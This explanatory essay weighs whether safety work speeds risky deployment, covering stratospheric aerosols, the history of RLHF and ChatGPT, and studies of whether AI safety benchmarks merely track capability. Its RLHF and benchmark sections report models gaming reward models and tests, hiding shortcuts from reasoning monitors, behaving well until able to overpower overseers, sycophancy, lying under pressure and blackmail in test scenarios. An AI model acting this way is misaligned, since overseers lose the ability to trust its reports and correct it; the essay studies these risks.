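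Aerosols hide warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. If war, sabotage or a political decision stopped the flights, most of the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two and the hidden warming would return quickly, which scientists call termination shock. Because the particles don't stay up long, a government could end the programme soon after discovering a problem. But to avoid a shock, it would have to reduce the flights slowly, and a programme that had hidden 1.5°C of warming would have much more cooling to phase out than one that had hidden 0.3°C.

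The effects would also differ between regions. O'Loughlin and Visioni report that in climate models, reducing sunlight evenly cools the tropics too much and the poles too little. In model simulations, nearly every region would end up closer to its past climate than under unchecked warming, but projected changes in local rainfall differ between models. A country that suffered a drought might blame the aerosols whether they were silica or sulphate. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law, quoted by Young, asks who would control "the global thermostat".

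A safer particle could expose people to more of these dangers by making governments willing to start a programme, or to run a larger and longer one. In a hypothetical case, a government plans to cool the Earth by 0.3°C with sulphate, and each tenth of a degree brings 10 units of expected harm, 4 from ozone loss and heating and 6 from everything else. A particle that avoided the ozone loss and heating would cut the total harm from 30 units to 18. If the government then doubled the cooling to 0.6°C, the total would rise to 36. This example leaves out the benefit of less warming, which would also grow.

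If the government would otherwise have used no aerosols, the safer particle adds 18 units of harm at 0.3°C instead of removing 12. The programme could still be worthwhile if it prevented more than 18 units of harm from heat, floods and crop failures. If governments also cut emissions more slowly because they had a safer way to cool the Earth, the programme would have to offset more warming, and the Earth would warm more sharply if it stopped.

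A safer particle could also make termination less likely, because a government that discovered severe ozone damage might stop abruptly, and a cleaner particle would give it less reason to. This advantage depends on finding the particle's side effects in advance. The eruption of Pinatubo gave scientists a natural test of sulphate, but there has been no such test of coated silica spheres. An unexpected fault might appear only after the programme had become large, when stopping would be most dangerous.

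Stardust's tagged particles might ease some disputes by showing who had released them and helping scientists measure the cooling. The company compares this with the monitoring that supports treaties on nuclear material and the ozone layer. The tags could help countries check whether others were keeping an agreement, but countries would still have to agree on how much cooling they wanted. The tags would be of little use against a country that released ordinary sulphur dioxide instead.

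### Sixty years without large-scale use

*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) dates the first papers on reflecting sunlight to the 1960s, and no one has deployed aerosols on a large scale since. This is good evidence that research does not quickly or inevitably lead to use, but much weaker evidence against a small annual risk of deployment. If the chance of deployment had been 1% every year, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing none in 60 years.

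Most of the research in that period was computer modelling. Nobody had a particle ready to manufacture or a fleet that could spread it, and there was less warming than there is now, so governments had less reason to act. A safer particle could not have increased use before anyone had developed one. The record is therefore better evidence of the effect of studying aerosols in general than of the effect of making them safer.

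It is also unclear what has been holding governments back. A particle like Stardust's could remove an important barrier if they are mainly worried about ozone loss and stratospheric heating, but it should make much less difference if they are mainly worried about termination, unequal effects and conflict. The people who stopped SCoPEx cared more about where the research might lead than about the calcite, which suggests that a safer particle would not change their minds. A government in a climate emergency might reason differently. Clearer evidence would be a government that had rejected sulphate because of its side effects and then agreed to pay for silica.

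## Human-feedback training and the commercial chatbot

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, partly as a way to make AI do what people want. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success led other companies to put more money and effort into AI. OpenAI alone has more than a billion users of products that grew out of RLHF. Some people who worry about AI think this research did more to speed up AI development than to make AI safe. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, disagrees, and both sides have quantified their views.

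### How the training works

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. That makes it good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. In Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike says that if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with similar requests, such as explaining the big bang to a six-year-old.

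*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to fix this. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to many of the roughly 13,000 prompts in a training set. The model learned to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them at a time, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

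OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited amount of human judgement can guide a great deal of training.

If the reward model gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

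*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

The gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring one. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 points raises it to 95%. When a contractor prefers the lower-scoring answer, training raises that answer's score and lowers the other's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

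The reward model is only a rough copy of people's judgement, and too much training against it produces answers that score well but that nobody would want. Christiano has described a model that OpenAI trained too hard to write cheerful text. Whatever the prompt, it ended up describing a wedding party. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the model that supervised tuning had produced. An answer's reward became

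score − *β* × ln(new probability/old probability)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose *β* is 0.2 and an answer scores 3, but the model has become 1,000 times as likely to write it. The penalty is 0.2 × 6.9, or about 1.4, which leaves 1.6. An answer that scores 2 and is no more likely than before keeps its full 2 points, so training favours it.

### Why safety researchers developed it

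Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is hard to write down for a task such as scrambling an egg. A formula that roughly describes the goal may reward behaviour that nobody intended. Christiano and colleagues linked this difficulty to the worry that advanced AI might pursue goals that differ from ours, and proposed learning the reward from people's choices.

The researchers showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which was better. Each choice took three to five seconds. The system learned most of the tasks with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the researchers did not know how to describe in a formula. They wrote that removing the need for a ready-made reward could expand the reach of machine learning. They therefore hoped for wider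 use as well as safety from the beginning.

Christiano did not expect this basic method to be enough for very capable AI. He thought people would struggle to judge its actions, and that a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help people judge other systems. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later. He hoped a working version would change their minds. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first project using RLHF on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over that team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

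### What InstructGPT achieved

OpenAI called the models it trained this way InstructGPT. The smallest had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion, but the contractors preferred the smaller model's answers. The table shows the other main results, mostly for the largest InstructGPT model.

| Test | InstructGPT's result |
|---|---|
| Preference over GPT-3 of the same size | 85% of comparisons |
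| Preference over GPT-3 with examples added to the prompt | 71% |
| Preference over supervised tuning alone | 73% |
| Invented information in tasks such as summarising | 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic text after a request to be respectful | About 25% less than GPT-3 |
| Toxic text without such a request | About the same as GPT-3 |
| Toxic text after a request for it | Much more than GPT-3 |
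| Social bias | No overall improvement |

InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a set of questions that tempt people into false answers. But the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which people liked very much, did slightly worse on these questions than a GPT-3 of the same size, so people's preference for a model is evidently not a reliable measure of its truthfulness.

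The toxicity results are also mixed. The version with supervised tuning alone produced the least toxic text, but people liked its answers least in that test, and the answers may just have been very short or broken. InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful requests. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Leike acknowledged to Kahn that a model so good at following instructions could be easier to abuse.

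The result was very good for OpenAI's business. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models. They had tried to preserve the model's other abilities because companies might not adopt a safety technique that made a product worse. The technique's low cost and usefulness to customers gave companies a reason to use it even if they cared little about safety.

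In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers of its only commercial product, which let other companies build on its models.

### ChatGPT and the chatbots that companies withdrew

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the work began after an earlier question-answering project. People wanted to ask follow-up questions, so conversation seemed the natural next step. The team built on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. Schulman said conversation also made the contractors' job easier, because people already had an idea how a helpful robot should behave, whereas completing a text "in a nice way" was a vague task. The resulting model behaved more sensibly and was better at identifying its own limits.

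OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), they saw chatbots as a backwater and debated building a narrower tool for meetings or coding. Some wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, partly to collect feedback on its flaws. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, says in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team did not want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

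The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google's managers reportedly treated ChatGPT as an emergency, and in February the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Billions of dollars from Microsoft had helped OpenAI build the technology, according to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*. Microsoft promised billions more in January 2023, although newspapers had reported talks about new funding before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026 it reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products.

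Earlier chatbots had lasted much less time.

| Chatbot | Problem | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, March 2016) | Users got it to post racist messages | Withdrew it within a day |
| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Produced false scientific text | Withdrew it after three days |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | Also made up facts | Kept it available and updated it |
| Bing chatbot (Microsoft, February 2023) | Sent strange and hostile replies | Limited the length of conversations |

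Tay and Galactica suggest that bad behaviour was a barrier to deployment, and RLHF probably helped ChatGPT get past it. But ChatGPT also differed from them in other ways. Tay used much older technology and learned from the people who were trying to corrupt it. Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for scientists, so invented research defeated its purpose, while OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as an experiment. The commercial value of chatbots was also clearer by February 2023, which may explain why Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot running after it gave replies that might have led a company to withdraw an earlier product.

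Use grew far more than the safety of each answer improved. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, but use much more than doubled, so the total number of invented statements rose. Most of these errors presumably did little harm, and people gained a useful product. The more serious worry is that ChatGPT's success brought powerful AI closer before anyone knew how to control it.

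### The numbers in dispute

In 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He argued that the method did not yet matter much to companies' profits, that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

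A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that at least half of that effect came from RLHF.

The critic reached the $10 billion figure by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Investment might vary by half from year to year, and products such as ChatGPT might explain half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to add $10 billion. Another reader thought the large companies could not spend money on AI nearly that fast. After seeing the UBS estimate of user numbers, the critic raised the estimated impact by half.

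Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he accepted it when it was measured against such a broad total, which it would increase by 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about what the money would do.

| Question | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner did ChatGPT's release make powerful AI likely to arrive? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF? | Little, since training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect | At least half |
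| Would others have used RLHF anyway? | Yes, when it mattered commercially | Doubtful without the safety researchers |

The critic's estimate is higher partly because ChatGPT's success drew money towards the most general and powerful AI, where the critic thought each dollar would speed progress three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI investment. If RLHF accounted for half of the critic's 8 to 16 weeks, its share was four to eight weeks, roughly ten times Christiano's estimate for his own work. All these figures depend on guesses about how investors would have behaved without ChatGPT, though the disagreements about training methods and competitors are easier to check.

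### What supervised tuning could do alone

The contractors' preferences count against Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised version's 73% of the time and to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Under the comparison formula, these rates correspond to gaps of about 1.0 and 1.7 points, so supervised tuning would have provided about 0.7 of the 1.7 points, or two-fifths of the improvement. This estimate is rough because people's preferences between three models do not always add up this way.

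Better supervised methods could have closed much of that gap. Schulman told Patel that copying human-written answers once would not have been enough, because it is hard for a model to match text it would not have written itself. But he thought people could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT, though not easily, by repeatedly editing the model's own answers and training it on the results. He also said that putting a chat interface on another OpenAI model from shortly before ChatGPT would have come fairly close, but that model had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

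Before ChatGPT, OpenAI was already selling text-davinci-002, a 2022 model trained without reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's model index, it learned by imitating answers that people had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF and came out just before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. One reader found ChatGPT far better at conversation than text-davinci-002, though OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between them.

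The critic thought the Bing chatbot proved that a commercial chatbot needs RLHF. Someone had guessed that Microsoft trained it on example conversations without RLHF, and the critic considered the result too badly behaved to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Microsoft also limited the chatbot's conversations rather than withdrawing it, so it was evidently possible to sell.

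Another reader offered a better version of the critic's argument, suggesting that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent terrible ones. Companies may care most about the terrible ones when deciding whether to release a chatbot. The InstructGPT study gives this idea little support, because supervised tuning alone produced the least toxic text. However, its tests did not resemble millions of people trying to get terrible answers from a public chatbot.

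Supervised tuning could probably have produced a popular chatbot, though a somewhat worse one that took more work. Much of ChatGPT's success came from things that did not depend on human-feedback training, including a stronger underlying model, a free website and a conversational format.

### Who else would have built it

Schulman's career is important evidence for both sides. He was a reinforcement learning researcher who helped invent the algorithm that InstructGPT used, and he told Patel that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3. Christiano took this as a sign that Schulman would have tried something like RLHF anyway. The critic thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that the work would speed up commercial AI. Schulman did move to Anthropic in 2024, saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment. But he also co-wrote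 the InstructGPT study with Christiano and Leike, so his team hardly discovered the method independently.

Other companies had used RLHF to train assistants before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic described one in April 2022, and DeepMind described another, Sparrow, that September. The critic had excluded Anthropic because former OpenAI staff founded it. Sparrow was not fully independent of OpenAI either, since one of its senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models. Both groups also had safety motives, so their work does not show that purely commercial researchers would have developed the method as soon.

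Once ChatGPT had shown how much such a product could earn, other companies moved quickly. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT, with a chat version trained on more than a million human comparisons. That speed supports Christiano's view that companies would have adopted RLHF before long anyway. But Meta could read the papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had published, and it would have needed more time without them.

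Most plausibly, safety researchers brought a good commercial chatbot forward by months, not by many years. Christiano suggested asking how much investment came earlier, and how much earlier, instead of treating all of it as new. For example, if a rival would have released something similar six months later, much of the $10 billion would have arrived then anyway. Apart from the training method, OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT also mattered. DeepMind and Anthropic both had RLHF-trained assistants that they had not released to the public.

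### Whether the practice helped alignment

Christiano weighed this acceleration against what researchers learned. He argued that they could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had tried the basic solution, because nobody takes an imagined failure of RLHF seriously while simpler problems remain unsolved. More ambitious methods also reuse parts of RLHF. In one proposal, two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, and the judge's decisions are used to train them much as human feedback is in RLHF. He also thought that holding back a useful method would only delay progress temporarily, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then catch up abruptly when they found out.

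Some of the follow-up work happened. In 2023 OpenAI started a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to find ways to align AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Leike told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI did not believe RLHF would keep working as AI advanced, because it depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, while the commercial product that RLHF had helped create kept growing.

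Christiano thought the most convincing argument against the value of his own early work was that researchers could have waited for companies to adopt RLHF and spent the time on something else, with little loss to the later work. Most of the methods that built on RLHF did not work well on models as capable as GPT-3 and began to work only on later ones. He had expected debate and similar ideas to show interesting results on models about a hundredth of the size that turned out to be necessary.

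Critics also feared that RLHF would hide problems by removing their visible symptoms. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise use cruder fixes that hid the same symptoms. His reply addresses the concern better for researchers, who can study models trained without RLHF, than for the public. Most people see only the finished product, as Guest and colleagues pointed out when they suggested that the Bing chatbot's bad behaviour had been a useful warning.

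### What RLHF left unsolved

An answer can persuade a person without being right. In an early example from training with human feedback, a robot fooled its judges by putting its hand between the camera and an object. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, warned that engineers could not run RLHF on a language model for long before it learned to game the reward model (quoted in Willison, 2024).

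RLHF also doesn't determine whose preferences should count. The contractors who trained InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI wrote their instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts. By 2024 OpenAI had published rules for balancing the wishes of users, developers, the company and everyone else. Schulman said the company would have to think about RLHF very differently before relying on it for higher-stakes decisions, and that its methods at the time might not be enough.

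Training after the initial learning from text has nevertheless become a major source of improvement. Patel pointed out that the 2024 version of GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on a chess-style rating, meaning people would prefer its answers to the original's about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to this later training, including better data and more rounds of feedback.

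### Training in 2026 and pleasing the grader

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process. Developers still begin with text prediction and supervised tuning, and still use human preferences to improve a model's style and helpfulness. In lecture slides, Lambert explains that reinforcement learning makes a model more flexible and engaging by letting it learn from comparisons of whole answers, but that supervised tuning remains the foundation.

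The newer method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model when its mathematical answer is correct or its code passes a set of tests. This avoids some of the weaknesses of human judgement and allows much longer training. It is harder to use for jokes or summaries, which have no single right answer, so developers still need people's preferences or another model's judgement. The program can also reward bad answers, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job.

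This training might teach a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards, even when the user wants something else. InstructGPT showed a mild form of this. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told the contractors who scored its answers to reward humility. Christiano expects a far more dangerous form in some very capable systems, which would behave well until they could overpower their overseers and then cheat to get the reward. He thinks researchers can learn how to prevent this by training weak models under even weaker overseers and watching what the models do.

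Training a model on many kinds of task could strengthen its tendency to please the grader. Trying to work out what the grader wants can earn rewards in nearly all of them, while a habit that earns rewards in only one kind gets little reinforcement. Developers have a commercial reason to make training more varied, because customers want models that can do many things.

Penalising bad behaviour can also teach a model to conceal it. In an invented example, a model takes shortcuts in 20% of its tasks and mentions them in its written reasoning in 10%. If its developer penalises every mention, the model might still take shortcuts in 20% of tasks but mention them in only 2%. A developer who judged the model by its written reasoning would think the penalty had removed four-fifths of the shortcuts, and might therefore release the model more widely.

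## Whether AI safety tests measure something other than capability

RLHF made chatbots both better behaved and more useful, and other AI safety work might do the same. To find out, researchers compare many models on safety and capability tests. If more capable models nearly always do better on a safety test, a developer can get a higher score on it just by building a more capable model. Researchers who try to improve scores on that test may also make models more capable without meaning to.

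### The 2024 comparison

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for dozens of models in *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to give each model a single capability score, the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

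Next, they scored each safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model, and compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on capability. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which, when no models tie, is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²)/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a safety test puts five models in the same order as capability does, except that the bottom two swap places and so do the top two. Four models are then one place out, the squared differences add up to 4, and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

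For comparison, students' math scores on the two main US college entrance exams correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
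| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Giving answers people prefer (two tests) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round safety training (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding unethical behaviour in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
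| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests rose strongly with capability. These included tests of whether a model gives answers people prefer, which RLHF trains it to do. The safety tests included QuALITY and GPQA because researchers had used them to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. Researchers now commonly use GPQA to measure capability.

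Tests with similar aims could correlate with capability in opposite directions. More capable models were better at recognising what is right but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they advised researchers to measure each test's correlation with capability instead of relying on that distinction.

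More capable models almost inevitably do worse on WMDP, which tests weapons knowledge, because a model scores well by getting the questions wrong. WMDP scores therefore track capability as closely as ETHICS scores do, but in the opposite direction. A low score is still a warning, since a model that knows more can give more help to someone planning an attack.

The choice of formula can turn a safety test into a capability test. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for being wrong often, and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.1²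 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

Developers have reported test results as safety progress even when those results correlate with capability. One bias test includes easier questions that its creators added only for comparison. Google DeepMind presented scores on these questions as a safety result, even though they had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

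### What researchers have found since

Some of these correlations have changed as models improved. Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA at first, because they repeated more misconceptions, but later did better. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the 2024 study, predicted that sycophancy might follow the same pattern.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) seems to measure something other than capability. It put models under pressure to give a false answer, for example in a press statement, and also asked them about the same fact neutrally. A model counted as lying if its answer under pressure contradicted its neutral answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts (a correlation of 0.87) but score lower on honesty (−0.60). The test may overstate the honesty of weak models, since a model with no settled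 belief about a question cannot lie about it.

A later blog post, *Smarter models lie less*, compared MASK scores with three capability tests, using 22 to 25 models per test, and found positive correlations of 0.32, 0.58 and 0.59. The lowest could easily be due to chance. Its author warned that capable models might recognise the test and pretend to be honest, or might have become more evasive, which MASK does not count as lying. Developers may also have trained newer models to be more honest, in which case capability did not cause the improvement.

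*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Across 20 models, general knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at customer service tasks. But across 21 models, its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44. When the team expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, and the data were consistent with both no relationship and one as strong as before.

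They also showed that a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 2024 study had only 26 chat models, so its moderate correlations are also uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain those above 0.8.

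Several other measurements suggest that safety depends more on what developers do than on capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak link between a model's popularity ranking and its tendency to choose dangerous actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. In one case, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many harmful biology requests, while finding one for a system released six months later took more than seven hours.

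*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's lives. In its results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on their developer.

It is less clear whether the tests that don't correlate strongly with capability all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the 2024 data and finds little correlation among most of them, except among the three jailbreak tests. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 leading models on 37 kinds of behaviour in longer conversations, found that models that scored well on one behaviour tended to score well on others. This could be because good safety training improves many behaviours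 at once, or because the scores all depend on capability.

RLHF is therefore not a reliable guide to all safety work. Training models to give answers people like, or to make fewer factual errors, probably makes them more capable or useful. Making a model harder to jailbreak or less likely to deceive seems largely separate from making it more capable. The Center for AI Safety, which led the 2024 study, now ranks models on a separate Risk Index. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, the index covers jailbreaks, overconfidence and lying under pressure.

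### The advice to add little capability

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the 2024 study, had earlier written *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) with Mazeika. The paper uses the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure how a new method affects both safety and capability, and to show that it improves the balance between them. They think more cautious researchers should try to add no capability at all.

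Their reason is that a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal. If a method improves a safety score by making the model more capable, its overall effect on safety is therefore unclear. Companies are already working hard on capability, so safety researchers contribute most by working on problems that ordinary progress would not solve.

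Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image models are usually better at it, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy. For truthfulness, they recommend working on calibration and honesty rather than making a model know more facts, because that adds capability.

They were more critical of training on people's preferences, because people prefer smarter models. They suggested teaching models lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. But scores on ETHICS, a test of moral understanding, later turned out to track capability more closely than scores on either test of people's preferences. It is evidently hard to predict which work will satisfy the rule.

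Some safety work improves something other than capability. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce problems such as deception in a model while preserving its capability. The agents' best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

Critics object that the rule would exclude most research that solves a real problem. AI is too unreliable for companies to use in many jobs, and its confident false statements discourage them from putting it in their products. Any work that made models much more robust or honest would make them more valuable. Even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might show developers how to build better ones.

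Defenders of the rule reply that commercial value and general capability are different. Image models trained to resist attacks, for example, tend to become less accurate on ordinary pictures. This is a good answer to the worry that safety research will bring more powerful AI sooner, but not to the worry that companies will use AI more widely, since a less accurate but more reliable model may be the one they can sell.

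The critics also argue that researchers should weigh the safety a project adds against the capability it adds. Suppose one project would add 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another requiring the same effort would add 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. If each unit of capability does as much harm as losing *X* units of safety, the second project adds a net 10 − *X* units of safety, which is better than the first if *X* is less than 9. Hendrycks and Mazeika's main proposal, a better ratio of safety to capability, also allows for some capability gain. But a ratio taken literally would favour the first project however little safety it added, because it adds no capability, so subtracting the harm is a better way to compare them.

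Nobody has measured how much safety research speeds up AI progress. One critic guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored capability side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Adding the same number of people to capability research might speed it up by 3%. If that is right, avoiding every side effect would sacrifice a lot of safety for little delay. But the guess is about typical research, and an unusually useful method like RLHF could have a much larger effect.

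### Safety gains that leave capability scores unchanged

A safety method can increase deployment without raising any capability score. A filter that blocks questions about weapons does not make a model better at mathematics, but a company might decide to release the model because of it. Limiting safety research to methods that add little capability gives no protection if use then grows enough to raise total risk.

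Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They answered that many companies clearly had no credible safety efforts, but that researchers should guard against the problem in future. Defenders of the rule also accept that companies are more likely to deploy a system that people think is safe, but they expect this effect to matter much less than direct work on capability. Their expectation is harder to believe now than it was in 2022, because some companies now hold back models they consider dangerous.

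A test that closely tracks capability can still measure real harm. Someone who follows false medical advice may be hurt whether or not the model was capable of answering correctly, so a more knowledgeable model that makes fewer such errors is safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues' argument is mainly about where safety researchers should spend their time. If ordinary progress will reduce a problem anyway, researchers can do more good by working on other problems.

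A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test useful either. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues found a serious flaw in R-Judge, which asks models to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. In another test, AgentHarm, a model that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe, which favours incompetent models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found shortcomings in how they measure risk.

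Comparing models also cannot show what one safety method does, because models differ in size, data and training. Researchers have to test the same model before and after applying the method. Rank correlation ignores the size of an improvement. If three models, from least to most capable, score 90.1, 90.2 and 90.3 on a safety test, the rank correlation between capability and safety is 1, even though the models are almost equally safe.

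A model's risk also depends on how people use it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that testing a model by itself is not enough to establish how well it will behave in use. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) judges that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, but not enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a new model makes serious errors half as often, but people trust it with decisions where each error does four times as much damage, the risk per use doubles.

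## AI models held back until safeguards were ready

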